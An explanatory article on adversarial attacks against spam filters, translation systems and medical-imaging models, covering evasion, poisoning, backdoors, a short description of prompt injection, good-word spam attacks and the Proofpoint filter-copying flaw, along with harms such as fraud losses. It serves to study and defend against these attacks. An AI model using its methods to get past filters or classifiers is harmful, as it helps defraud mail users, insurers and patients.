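# Adversarial attacks on spam filters, machine translation and medical-imaging AI

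## What does it mean to attack a spam filter, a translator or a diagnostic model?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people deliberately make learned models fail and how to stop them. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than handwritten rules. To make a spam filter, for instance, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a collection of past emails. An attacker can therefore interfere with the model's training examples or with the inputs it receives once finished. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published to give the field a common vocabulary.

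### What goes in and what comes out

A spam filter turns a message into a score. In the classic design, naive Bayes, the program counts how often each word occurs in past spam and in past wanted mail. A word seven times as common in spam adds about 2 to the score (the natural logarithm of 7), and one seven times as common in wanted mail subtracts about 2. The sum over all the words, plus a starting value for how common spam is, estimates the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam. If the score exceeds a threshold, the message goes to the spam folder; otherwise it goes to the inbox. Large mail services combine several models to make this decision. Gmail's defences included a reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep neural network, as Bursztein described in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018).

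A diagnostic model receives an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three for a colour photograph of the skin. A neural network transforms the grid layer by layer and outputs a probability for each disease it covers, such as 0.83 for pneumonia and 0.04 for a collapsed lung. These probabilities need not add up to 1, because a patient can have both conditions or neither. Here too, someone has to choose the threshold above which the software raises an alert.

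A translation program works differently, making a chain of classifications. It splits the source sentence into whole words and fragments of words. It then computes a probability for every piece in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, chooses one (usually the likeliest, or the one that fits the best of several candidate sentences), appends it to the output, and repeats the computation with that piece added to the input. It stops when it reaches a special end marker. A translation thirty pieces long therefore takes thirty classifications, each of which depends on all the earlier ones, so a small disturbance early in the sentence can change the rest of it. No single threshold separates right translations from wrong ones, so anyone measuring an attack must first define what counts as a failure, such as a worse translation overall, a missing clause, or a particular word that the attacker wanted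 to see.

### Two kinds of error

For a filter or a diagnostic model the errors are easier to name. A *false positive* is a harmless case flagged as harmful, such as wanted mail in the spam folder or a healthy scan called diseased. A *false negative* is a harmful case passed as harmless: phishing in the inbox, or a missed tumour. The threshold trades one for the other. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 200 of them spam, and the filter gives each a score between 0 and 1 (the counts are invented):

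| Threshold | Spam blocked | Spam delivered (false negatives) | Wanted mail blocked (false positives) | Wanted mail delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 190 | 10 | 24 | 776 |
| 0.80 | 172 | 28 | 6 | 794 |
| 0.95 | 130 | 70 | 1 | 799 |

All three rows use the same model. The best row depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Missing a job offer is worse than seeing one more advertisement, so mail services tend to choose a row near the bottom of the table. A clinic that screens for cancer has reason to choose one near the top, even though this sends more healthy people for follow-up.

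Real filters show the same trade-off. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, tested a naive Bayes filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. They set the penalty for blocking a legitimate message at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for letting spam through. By their formula, the filter at the lowest setting blocks a message only if it is at least 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not; at the highest setting, the ratio is about 500. As the penalty went up, the number of spam messages let through rose from 94 to 165, and the number of legitimate messages blocked fell from 2 to 1. Some filters have a middle category, such as the "unsure" label in SpamBayes, an open-source filter that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues studied in *The security of machine learning* (2010).

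### Evasion, and what "close" means

*Evasion* is altering an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. If x is the original input and f is the model, the attacker looks for an x′ close to x for which f(x′) differs from f(x). The altered input x′ is an *adversarial example*, and the change, δ = x′ − x, is the *perturbation*. Sometimes any wrong output will do, but in a targeted attack the attacker wants a specific one, such as a named disease or a chosen word in the translation.

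If the altered input did not have to stay close to the original, the problem would be trivial. Anyone can change a model's output by replacing a scan of a tumour with a scan of a healthy chest, but the model would then be right about the scan it received. So a result about evasion means little unless the reader knows how large a perturbation was allowed.

For images, researchers usually state the limit on an attacker's changes as a number. They may cap the change to any single pixel (written ℓ∞), the overall size of the change measured as a geometric distance (ℓ2), or the number of pixels that change at all (ℓ0). For example, an attacker allowed to shift every pixel by up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 can alter the whole picture in a way few people would notice. These measures only approximate what people can see.

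Text cannot be changed in such fine steps. There is nothing halfway between "cheap" and "free", every edit is visible in principle, and adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Researchers therefore count edits or weight them, and require that the meaning survive. Dalvi and colleagues counted one unit for each word their simulated spammer added or, in another version, replaced with a synonym. Preserving meaning matters most in translation, because if an edit changes what the source sentence means, a different translation is correct. A spammer has more freedom, since the new message need not resemble the old one as long as, in Dalvi and colleagues' account, it still helps to sell the product.

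### What the attacker knows

In a *white-box attack* the attacker knows the model's internal parameters. The most useful thing to compute from them is the gradient. Let s(x) be the model's score for some output, for instance its probability of pneumonia. The gradient is a list with one number gᵢ for each input value xᵢ, and it describes what happens to the score under a small perturbation:

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

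The sign of gᵢ determines whether the attacker should raise or lower that input value, and its size is roughly how much the score will move per unit of change. One gradient computation ranks every pixel by its effect on the score, so the attacker doesn't have to try changes blindly. Since an image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, many tiny changes in the right direction can add up to a large change in the score. The approximation holds only near x, so stronger attacks take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat.

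An attacker hardly needs calculus for naive Bayes, because the score is a sum of word weights, and those weights serve as the gradient. For a neural network that processes text, the gradient can suggest promising replacements, but the attacker then has to test real words, because words can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps.

In a *black-box attack*, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. If the outputs include a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and seeing how the score changes. If they include only the final label, the attacker can search for the boundary where the label changes and follow it. Recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. That many queries are easy to run against a copy of the software on one's own computer but conspicuous when sent to a mail provider.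 Bursztein advised providers to withhold confidence values and limit how often anyone can probe their systems.

An attacker may avoid the queries altogether through *transfer*, the success of an attack built on one model against another. Attackers usually train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its parameters, and send the resulting adversarial examples to the real target. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that examples often carry over to models with a different architecture or different training data, and even from a neural network to a decision tree. A common explanation is that models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between the classes. Transfer depends on how vulnerable the target is to begin with and how complex the substitute is, so keeping a model's parameters secret gives some protection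 but doesn't guarantee that attacks will fail.

### Changing what the model learns

*Poisoning* alters the training data rather than the input, so that the model learns something false. The attacker adds or changes examples, and the ordinary training procedure then produces different parameters. Many filters retrain regularly on new mail, and translation systems learn from text that their developers collect from the web, so outsiders may be able to contribute examples without breaking into anything. Sometimes the attacker also controls the labels (spam or wanted, diseased or healthy). The attack is harder when someone else assigns them.

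An attacker may aim to cause false negatives or false positives. Barreno and colleagues treat these as different security failures, because false negatives let harmful material in and false positives stop a service from doing its normal work. They also separate attacks on one chosen input from attacks that degrade the model's performance generally. Broad attacks tend to show up in the model's overall accuracy, which a narrow attack may barely change.

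A *backdoor* is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published version, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and gave those images a label of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned that label to any picture with the patch. A successful backdoor leaves the model working normally on pictures without the patch, so a test on clean data can miss it. The attacker has to act twice, once during training and again to put the trigger into a live input.

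Large language models, which can filter spam and translate text, are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts text in the material to be processed and the model follows it as an instruction. This is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions and that material as one stretch of text. The attacker needs no gradients or access to the training data, and the inserted text need not be small, because the attack relies on the model responding to what the words mean.

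### The spam filters of 2004

Spammers were already padding their mail with innocent words in the early 2000s, and Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest between spammers and filters mathematically. Many accounts still date the study of adversarial attacks from work on images in 2014, which Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) rightly call a misconception in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

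They described a game in which the spammer pays a cost W(x, x′) to change message x into x′ and earns a fixed reward if the filter lets it through. He looks for the cheapest change that brings the score below the threshold, and gives up if that change costs more than the reward. A provider that raises its threshold to protect wanted mail therefore lowers the spammer's cost. In the experiment, the reward covered up to 20 added words. The plain filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the additions and all 481 after them. Researchers report such results as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. Here the rate was 100%, because all 387 messages that the filter had previously caught got through.

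The researchers then built a filter that took the spammer into account. For each message, it added up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer's best strategy would have turned into that message. Misses fell back to 93, and no wanted mail was blocked. The recovery was large, but the filter had the spammer's exact costs and strategy, and the spammer had prepared his mail against the old filter. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, the new filter stayed ahead of the plain one, but its performance never settled because the same words kept moving between innocent and suspicious as the spammer added and dropped them.

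The spammer in this game also had complete knowledge of the filter. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic and asked instead how an attacker could reverse-engineer a classifier. Other researchers demonstrated poisoning attacks on a computer-worm detector in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. Around 2013, two groups, led by Szegedy and by Biggio, independently used gradients to generate adversarial examples. Szegedy's group coined that term and showed that such examples fool deep networks for image classification.

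Defences have followed the same pattern since 2004. A new defence works against the attacks its designers had in mind, but often fails against an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences this way. *Adversarial training*, which means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels, is among the few defences that have held up better. It usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it requires a lot of computation because the developer has to generate new attacks throughout training.

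## Who gains and who is harmed when each system is fooled?

Defences reduce accuracy and take computing time, so whether they are worth having depends on who would want to attack and how much damage they could do. Judging this requires knowing who profits from the wrong output, what access that person needs, who could notice the error, and whether anyone can undo the harm. The answers are clearest for email, because criminals already use it to steal large sums. For translation, the best-documented harms are accidents. For medical imaging, the case for expecting attacks rests largely on how doctors, hospitals and insurers already behave when money is at stake.

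### Mail: stolen payments and missing messages

A fraudster who gets a message past a spam filter gains only if the recipient acts on it, for example by typing a password into a fake login page or paying an invoice into the wrong account. The attack requires almost no special access, since anyone can email a stranger and open an account with the same provider to see which folder a test message lands in. Once the message reaches the inbox, usually only the recipient can notice the filter's error, and the fraudster has written the message to deceive that person.

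The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Two of its categories come closest to what a mail filter should stop. Phishing and spoofing was the most common complaint, with 191,561 reports, but losses were only $216 million, or about $1,100 per complaint. In business email compromise, a criminal breaks into or manipulates the accounts that a business uses for correspondence and gets a payment sent to the wrong place. This produced 24,768 complaints and $3.05 billion in losses, about $123,000 per complaint, and ranked second among all crime types by money lost, behind investment fraud.

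Australians lost A$2.03 billion to scams in 2024, about a quarter less than in 2023, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting Scams* (2025). Payment redirection, the closest Australian category to business email compromise, accounted for A$152.6 million of that, and phishing for A$84.5 million. The Australian and US totals are not strictly comparable, because the Australian centre combines victims' reports with data from banks and other bodies, while the FBI counts complaints.

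Nobody can tell from either set of figures how much of the money was lost because a filter was fooled. The FBI's definition of phishing includes text messages and phone calls, which mail filters don't check, and its definition of business email compromise includes hijacked phone numbers and virtual meetings. The FBI also assigns each complaint only one crime type, so a theft that began with a phishing email may be counted as identity theft or investment fraud. The combined total for the two categories, about $3.3 billion, is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on losses from fooled filters.

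Even when email was certainly involved, the complaint doesn't show what the filter did. If a criminal has stolen a supplier's password and writes from the supplier's real account, the message may contain nothing a filter could reasonably be expected to catch. In other cases, the filter may have caught the message and the recipient retrieved it from the spam folder. Phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, which could reflect better filtering, but could equally reflect a move to other channels or victims no longer reporting.

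Under-reporting may be large. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026) relays an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America that true losses were more than seven times what victims reported to the FBI. That estimate is extrapolated from the FBI's data, and it can't separate email from other channels either. The $893 million that the FBI labels "AI related" doesn't help, because the label means only that the complaint refers to artificial intelligence. It could cover a criminal who used a model to clone an executive's voice without necessarily fooling one. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) notes that business email compromise made up a little over $30 million of the $893 million.

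Victims can sometimes get their money back if they act fast. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop payments in 3,900 cases worth $1.16 billion, and banks froze 58% of that money. The team had a bank account to pursue in these cases, so 58% is not the typical victim's chance of recovery. Recovery can also depend on luck. A city government in Oregon got a $6 million transfer recalled partly because another victim had reported the same receiving account a month earlier. Stolen information is harder to recover, because changing a password doesn't erase what the thief has already learned from the correspondence.

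The opposite error, wanted mail that never arrives, has no category in the FBI's report, but it can also be expensive. In *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe* (2017), a law firm said it had never seen an emailed order awarding legal fees against its client. The firm had set its mail system to delete suspected spam without alerting anyone. By the time it learned of the order, the deadline for an appeal had passed, and a Florida appeals court refused to reset it. This was a configuration accident with no attacker involved, but a rival bidder for a contract, for example, could profit from causing the same result on purpose.

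An attacker who wants a filter to block someone else's legitimate mail has a harder task than a spammer, because he usually has to poison the data the filter learns from. He is also less likely to be found out, since the sender assumes the message arrived and the recipient doesn't know to look for it. If the filter only moved the message to the spam folder, the recipient can still act on it if he finds it before any deadline passes and before the provider empties the folder.

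### Translation: a reader who cannot check

A person who needs a translation usually can't read one of the two languages. He can tell when a sentence is clumsy, but not when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning. The writer of the original often can't catch the error either, since she may not read the translation or know that it exists. The error is then found only if someone asks a bilingual third person to check.

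The attacker needs very little access here too, because whoever writes the source text controls the model's input. ProPublica reported in 2019 that a US immigration service manual told officers to use free online translators on refugees' social media posts. An applicant with something to hide would gain from wording that comes out harmless in English. A seller might want a contract's conditions to come out milder in the buyer's language, and a propagandist might want a threat to disappear when a platform translates posts before moderating them. These motives are plausible but hypothetical. No figures like the FBI's exist for deliberate mistranslation, and the cases below are all accidents. They show how much damage a wrong translation can do and how long it can go unnoticed, but not how often anyone attacks a translator.

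In October 2017, Haaretz reported that Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. He had posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer at the West Bank settlement where he worked, with an Arabic caption wishing people good morning. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The bulldozer made the post look more threatening because attackers had used such vehicles before. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, though any of them could have quickly caught the error. The police questioned the man for several hours and released him, and Facebook apologised.

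In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, a 2018 Kansas case, a state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver whether he could search his car. The Spanish meant something closer to "Can I find the car?" The driver let the search go ahead, and the trooper found drugs. After hearing from professional interpreters, the judge ruled that the driver had not validly consented and excluded the evidence. A court can therefore undo some of the consequences of a mistranslation, but only after someone has paid to have it checked.

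Studies in hospitals offer better measurements of translation errors. In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) ran 647 sentences from 100 patients' written discharge instructions through Google Translate. The Spanish was accurate for 92% of the sentences and the Chinese for 81%. The researchers judged that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm. For Chinese, that is about 52 sentences, an average of roughly one for every two patients, though the errors probably weren't spread evenly.

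Translation accuracy can vary widely between languages. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) asked native speakers to judge 400 translations of common instructions. The translations preserved the meaning in 94% of cases for Spanish but only 55% for Armenian. One Armenian version told the patient to take an anti-tank missile for pain, where the English had recommended ibuprofen. A wrong dose in a well-formed sentence is more dangerous because the patient is less likely to notice the error.

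Both studies used older versions of Google Translate, so these percentages may not match the error rates of today's systems. The patient's position has changed less. She is still at home, often unwell, with instructions she cannot check against the original. She can ring the hospital to correct a misunderstanding about an appointment, but if she has already taken the wrong medicine, the call may come too late to prevent harm.

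### Medicine: an argument from the way insurers pay

In medicine, unlike in mail, several parties with money at stake supply the data that a model analyzes. The best-known account of their motives is a policy article in *Science* by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*. The article mainly concerns the United States, where insurers typically pay doctors and hospitals for each service.

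Health insurers process billions of claims a year, and their decisions direct trillions of dollars. To find claims they shouldn't pay, they use automated fraud detectors, increasingly built on machine learning. Doctors and hospitals supply the inputs to these detectors, since they choose the billing codes and write the notes. They also have a financial interest in what the detectors conclude, because they want payments to be high while insurers want them to be low.

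Finlayson and colleagues point out that many providers already act on this interest. Some bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed, which is known as upcoding, and some exaggerate anaesthesia times. In milder cases, every statement on the claim is true, but the doctor chooses what to submit for its effect on the insurer's decision. For example, the Endocrine Society advised its members not to bill under the code for metabolic syndrome when the patient is obese, because insurers tend to reject that combination. It recommended billing for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead.

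Insurers have begun to demand notes and images as proof that a claim is valid. If a model reads that proof, providers will probably have a reason to manipulate it. For example, if an insurer paid for mole removal only when a melanoma classifier flagged the photograph, a dishonest dermatologist would gain from a false positive. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) showed that an invisible change to the image could produce one.

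In this example the insurer loses money, and the people who pay its premiums eventually bear the cost. The patient has an unnecessary operation and perhaps a false suspicion of cancer on her record. A laboratory would find the removed tissue harmless, but that alone would not prove fraud, because doctors remove many suspicious moles that turn out to be benign. Specialists also disagree about borderline photographs, so an attacker who alters only those can expect to pass a human review. If an audit uncovers the fraud, the insurer can demand its money back, but the patient will still have a scar.

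The first three steps were already happening in 2019. The prediction was weaker, as the lead author, Finlayson, acknowledged in his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), published the same day. He didn't think attacks on imaging systems were "that realistic today", because he could find no insurer or regulator that used computer vision to approve anything. That has since changed somewhat, at least in dentistry, where the US company Overjet sells insurers software that reads the X-rays dentists attach to their claims.

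### Why craft pixels when ordinary fraud is cheaper?

A dishonest dermatologist can deceive an insurer without an algorithm by sending a photograph of someone else's melanoma or billing for an operation he never performed. Finlayson and colleagues accept this, and suggest that fraudsters would start with photographs of other patients' moles and turn to invisible perturbations of the image only after insurers had begun to check that the photographs showed the right patient.

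The dispute is about when that switch would pay. Let R be the payment for a successful claim and F the penalty if the insurer catches the fraud. A swapped photograph has a probability pₛ of being caught, and a crafted one has a probability p꜀, with an additional cost c for the crafting. If both fool the classifier equally well, the swap earns (1 − pₛ)R − pₛF on average, and the crafted image earns (1 − p꜀)R − p꜀F − c. Crafting is therefore the better choice only if

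(pₛ − p꜀)(R + F) > c

If the insurer has no check that catches swapped photographs more often than crafted ones, crafting brings in no extra money to cover its cost c, and ordinary fraud is more profitable. But suppose checks catch 5% of swapped photographs and 1% of crafted ones, the payment is $500 and the penalty is $50,000 (all invented numbers). Crafting is then worth up to $2,020 more per claim than swapping. The insurer can make such checks because medical images identify people. As Finlayson, Chung and colleagues observed, software can compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones or look for the same body in other people's claims, and a small perturbation leaves the identifying features in place. Crafting would also become more profitable if somebody sold the attack as a finished program, because c would fall.

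Finlayson's FAQ adds a reason that has little to do with detection. Many doctors who would never submit a stranger's photograph might be comfortable rotating or rescaling a real one, or choosing the most alarming of several pictures. This is believable and fits the billing practices described above. It makes it more likely that providers will choose favourable angles and wording, but it gives little support to the idea, suggested by the mole example, that they will compute perturbations. The *Science* article itself describes adding adversarial noise to a diagnostic image as overt fraud, so a doctor with scruples has as much reason to avoid it as to avoid submitting a stranger's photograph.

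The FAQ counts any data that someone crafts to influence a model as an adversarial attack, even an unaltered picture chosen from several. Attacks are already common under that definition, since it includes upcoding, but they are still only predicted under the narrower definition, which requires a deliberate change to the input.

The available evidence on current health-care fraud favours the objection. *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (2026) describes criminals who use generated identities to bill for patients who don't exist, and cloned voices to deceive insurers. These criminals use AI to fake people and paperwork rather than to fool diagnostic models.

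Tom Slee, a technology writer, made a different criticism in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (2019). He was concerned that honest doctors also shape their inputs. In his terms, a workaround is an input crafted to make a model correct a mistake, while an adversarial example makes the model commit one. Researchers can easily tell the two apart in a laboratory because they know the right answer, but in a clinic the right answer is often in doubt, so the same edit may be either.

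Finlayson and colleagues imagined a doctor who is certain that a patient needs a strong opioid and words the record so that an insurer's risk model will approve the prescription. Her wording corrects the model's error if she is right about the patient but helps to cause an addiction if she is wrong, and the model's operator sees the same text in both cases.

Slee objected to one of the defences in the *Science* article, which was to store a digital fingerprint of each image at the moment of capture and later check that the image has not changed. He thought it would stop workarounds along with fraud and turn doctors into data-entry clerks. That seems overstated for images, because any doctor, honest or dishonest, can still choose the camera angle before taking the picture. His complaint about whose behaviour counts as an attack is stronger. Insurers have been suspected of refusing claims they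 ought to pay, on the assumption that some patients and doctors won't appeal. An insurer that runs its own model can do this without an adversarial example, simply by moving the threshold. Security researchers who look for attackers among the people who submit data will not find it.

### Sabotage, lawsuits and drug trials

Someone might also want to harm a particular patient by hiding a tumour or inventing one. This attacker needs more access than a dermatologist with his own camera, because he has to alter the image between the scanner and the model, either as an insider or by breaking into the hospital's network. A radiologist who looks at the same scan may notice a tumour that the model missed, so the danger is greatest when no person checks the scan. A patient whose tumour is missed may not find out until the disease has spread. Finlayson's FAQ describes attacks of this kind as possible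 but not particularly likely, and compares them to hacking pacemakers, which researchers demonstrated more than a decade earlier but few people seem to have wanted to do.

In a lawsuit or disability claim, a plaintiff could profit from a scan that shows a false injury, and a defendant from one that hides a real injury. Either could alter an image before handing it over. But an invisible perturbation affects only a model, and the other side can hire a radiologist to read the scan. The perturbation would be useful mainly where an insurer uses software to settle small claims. Someone who wants to convince a court needs a forgery that deceives people, which is a different technique with its own evidence. A judgment obtained with such a forgery can be reopened if the original scan still exists and someone compares the two.

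Drug trials offer the largest reward to a single attacker. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug within four years of its approval. If a regulator let an algorithm measure whether tumours had shrunk, a company could make its drug seem to work by perturbing only the images taken after treatment. Each image would still show the right patient, and the company wouldn't have to break into anything because it already holds the data. Later trials might expose the deception and the regulator could withdraw its approval, but by then people would have taken an ineffective drug in place of a better one. As with insurance, the fraud works only if someone accepts the model's output without an independent reading of the scans.

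There appears to be no confirmed case on public record of anyone attacking a clinical model for profit or out of malice. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that cutting-edge attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where two of them worked, said that adversarial examples in general had not yet had a significant effect outside research. Later papers still argue from what could happen. A review of attacks in eye care, *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, repeats a hypothetical about insurance coverage from the 2018 experiment. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) says drug companies and health-care providers might exploit a manipulated model. Its manipulated models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease, but only in an experiment, with no patient at risk.

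How much this absence proves depends on the kind of attack. Sabotage that injured someone would probably lead to an investigation. Billing fraud that used invisible perturbations might not, since the image looks normal, belongs to the right patient and often shows a borderline case. Investigators could still catch the fraud through ordinary evidence, such as a tip from an employee or a melanoma rate five times that of neighbouring clinics. To prove how it was done, they would need the original image, and many clinics have no reason to keep a separate copy.

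## How do senders get spam past a filter that has learned from past mail?

When a filter scores a message by adding up the evidence from individual words, a spammer can lower the spam score by adding words the filter associates with legitimate mail, as Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer did, or by disguising words it associates with spam. In 2026, a phishing campaign used such a disguise in more than two million messages a day at its peak.

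### Good words

Suppose the words of a loan advertisement add up to a score of +4, and the filter blocks anything above 0 (the numbers are invented). Naive Bayes scores are logarithmic, so +4 means that the filter rates the message about 55 times as likely to be spam as not. The spammer adds ordinary words that are each about 1.65 times as common in wanted mail as in spam, so that each subtracts 0.5. Nine of them lower the score to −0.5, and the message goes to the inbox with the whole advertisement still in it. This works because naive Bayes treats every word as a separate piece of evidence, regardless of whether it has anything to do with the loan.

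Small choices in a filter's design can make this easier. SpamBayes counted a word only once per message, but POPFile, another filter of the time, counted every repetition. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) demonstrated that spammers could exploit this. In the example above, one good word repeated nine times would have the same effect as nine different ones, so the spammer would need to find only one.

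Finding good words is the hard part, because the spammer can't normally read the filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured this difficulty using two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or wanted mail. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but sets them all together to fit the labels as well as possible. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through.

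Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, probably because spammers had already been padding their mail with random words. Adding common English words helped, but the spammer needed at least 845 of them. Words that were frequent in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked better, and anyone could find them using public collections of text. With the best list for each filter, the spammer needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. However, the collection that worked best on one filter worked worst on the other.

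A spammer with an account behind the filter can also send himself test messages. Lowd and Meek's method starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changes words until it has a message that the filter only just counts as spam. If adding a single word gets this message past the filter, that word is a good one. The spammer can stop once he has enough good words, or keep testing to find the best.

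| How the spammer finds the words | Words needed, naive Bayes (test messages) | Words needed, maximum entropy (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Public word frequencies | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter outperformed naive Bayes, with 31% fewer false negatives at the same false-positive rate. It did worse against a spammer who could run tests, because it gave a few features very large weights. Adding just its strongest indicator of legitimate mail moved a typical blocked message 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter resists attack.

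Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but that 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. Their filters also blocked 10% of wanted mail, which would be intolerable in a real service, although some of those errors came from users mislabelling messages. When the researchers briefly tried filters that blocked only 5% of wanted mail, the attacks worked better.

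Researchers considered several defences and found that only frequent retraining worked. Looking for lists of unrelated words fails if the spammer finds ordinary paragraphs that contain the words he needs. Giving random wrong answers to test messages fails if he repeats each test and averages the results. The strongest attack reduced the amount of spam that a naive Bayes filter blocked by 87%, and the amount that a maximum entropy filter blocked by 99.9%. The researchers then retrained both filters on a batch of attacked messages. On a second batch, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before any attack, because the words the spammer had added now appeared in spam too and no longer made a message look legitimate.

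However, the spammer in that experiment kept using the same list of 1,000 words. Lowd and Meek assumed, and admitted they hoped, that a provider could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. Retraining on fresh mail also lets senders influence what the filter learns.

### Copying a commercial filter

A spammer who can see the filter's score, not just its verdict, needs far fewer tests. In the loan example, he could find a word's exact weight by comparing the advertisement's scores with and without that word. If the filter doesn't simply add up weights, he can train a substitute model on the scores he collects and use that model to prepare his attack.

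In 2019, researchers showed that senders could use the spam scores from Proofpoint Email Protection, a widely sold product, to get past its filter. The product wrote details of these scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. Anyone who collected the scores could build a "copy-cat" model and use it to write messages that scored well, according to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

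The product adds its headers on the recipient's side, where an outsider shouldn't be able to read them, but Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how they could leak. If a customer's system accepted mail for an address that didn't exist, a later server sent back a bounce message that still contained the scores. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for invalid addresses at the start, and said they could also stop adding the header.

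The company disputed how useful the copy was. The researchers had imitated an engine called MLX, which most customers ran alongside a newer one that adjusts its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient. The score in the headers was an interim result that the product didn't use directly to block spam. The company also updated its spam rules every five minutes. The flaw is officially rated low severity, at 3.7 out of 10.

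Proofpoint had an interest in playing the problem down, but its main objection is reasonable. A second engine that the attacker hasn't copied can still block a message that scores well on the first. Its argument about rule updates is weaker, since new rules would protect the product only if they changed the scores that the copy had learned to predict. Neither MITRE nor Proofpoint says how many crafted messages reached an inbox, so the case shows that outsiders could copy part of a commercial filter, but not that they could reliably get spam past the whole product.

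### Neural filters

Newer filters can consider words together instead of treating each one as separate evidence. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025 preprint, published in *Computers and Security* in 2026), Hotoğlu, Sen and Can tested whether this protects the filters. They trained six neural filters on a public collection of about 34,000 emails, where the non-spam messages came from employees of the energy company Enron.

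The simplest filter, a dense network, passes the whole message through fully connected layers. A convolutional network detects short patterns of words. An LSTM processes the words in order and retains information from earlier ones, and a fourth filter adds an attention layer that gives some words more influence than others. The last two filters are transformers, which relate every word to every other. One of these, DistilBERT, had been trained on a large body of general text before the researchers trained it on email.

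To choose which words to attack, they gave the LSTM one word at a time and recorded how spam-like it rated each. They then changed the chosen words and tested all six filters on the altered mail, so the figures for the other five show how well an attack designed using the LSTM works on other filters. About half of the test mail was spam, so a filter that let everything through would be about 50% accurate.

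| Filter (accuracy in %) | No attack | Letters inserted | Words replaced by "unknown" | Synonyms | Wanted sentence added to spam | Mail written by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 96.3 | 98.4 | 45.6 |
| Dense | 98.4 | 79.4 | 81.1 | 96.8 | 91.2 | 32.2 |
| Convolutional | 98.9 | 77.1 | 88.8 | 97.1 | 59.3 | 39.5 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 79.9 | 76.3 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 39.8 |
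| Transformer | 97.2 | 85.4 | 85.6 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 39.6 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 63.7 | 55.4 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 71.0 |

Adding a sentence from wanted mail to spam, the attack most similar to the good-word attack, did modest damage to five of the six filters. The exception was the convolutional network, at 59.3%, but that figure may be a mistake in the study's tables, because the counts behind it resemble those for the opposite attack, adding spam sentences to wanted mail.

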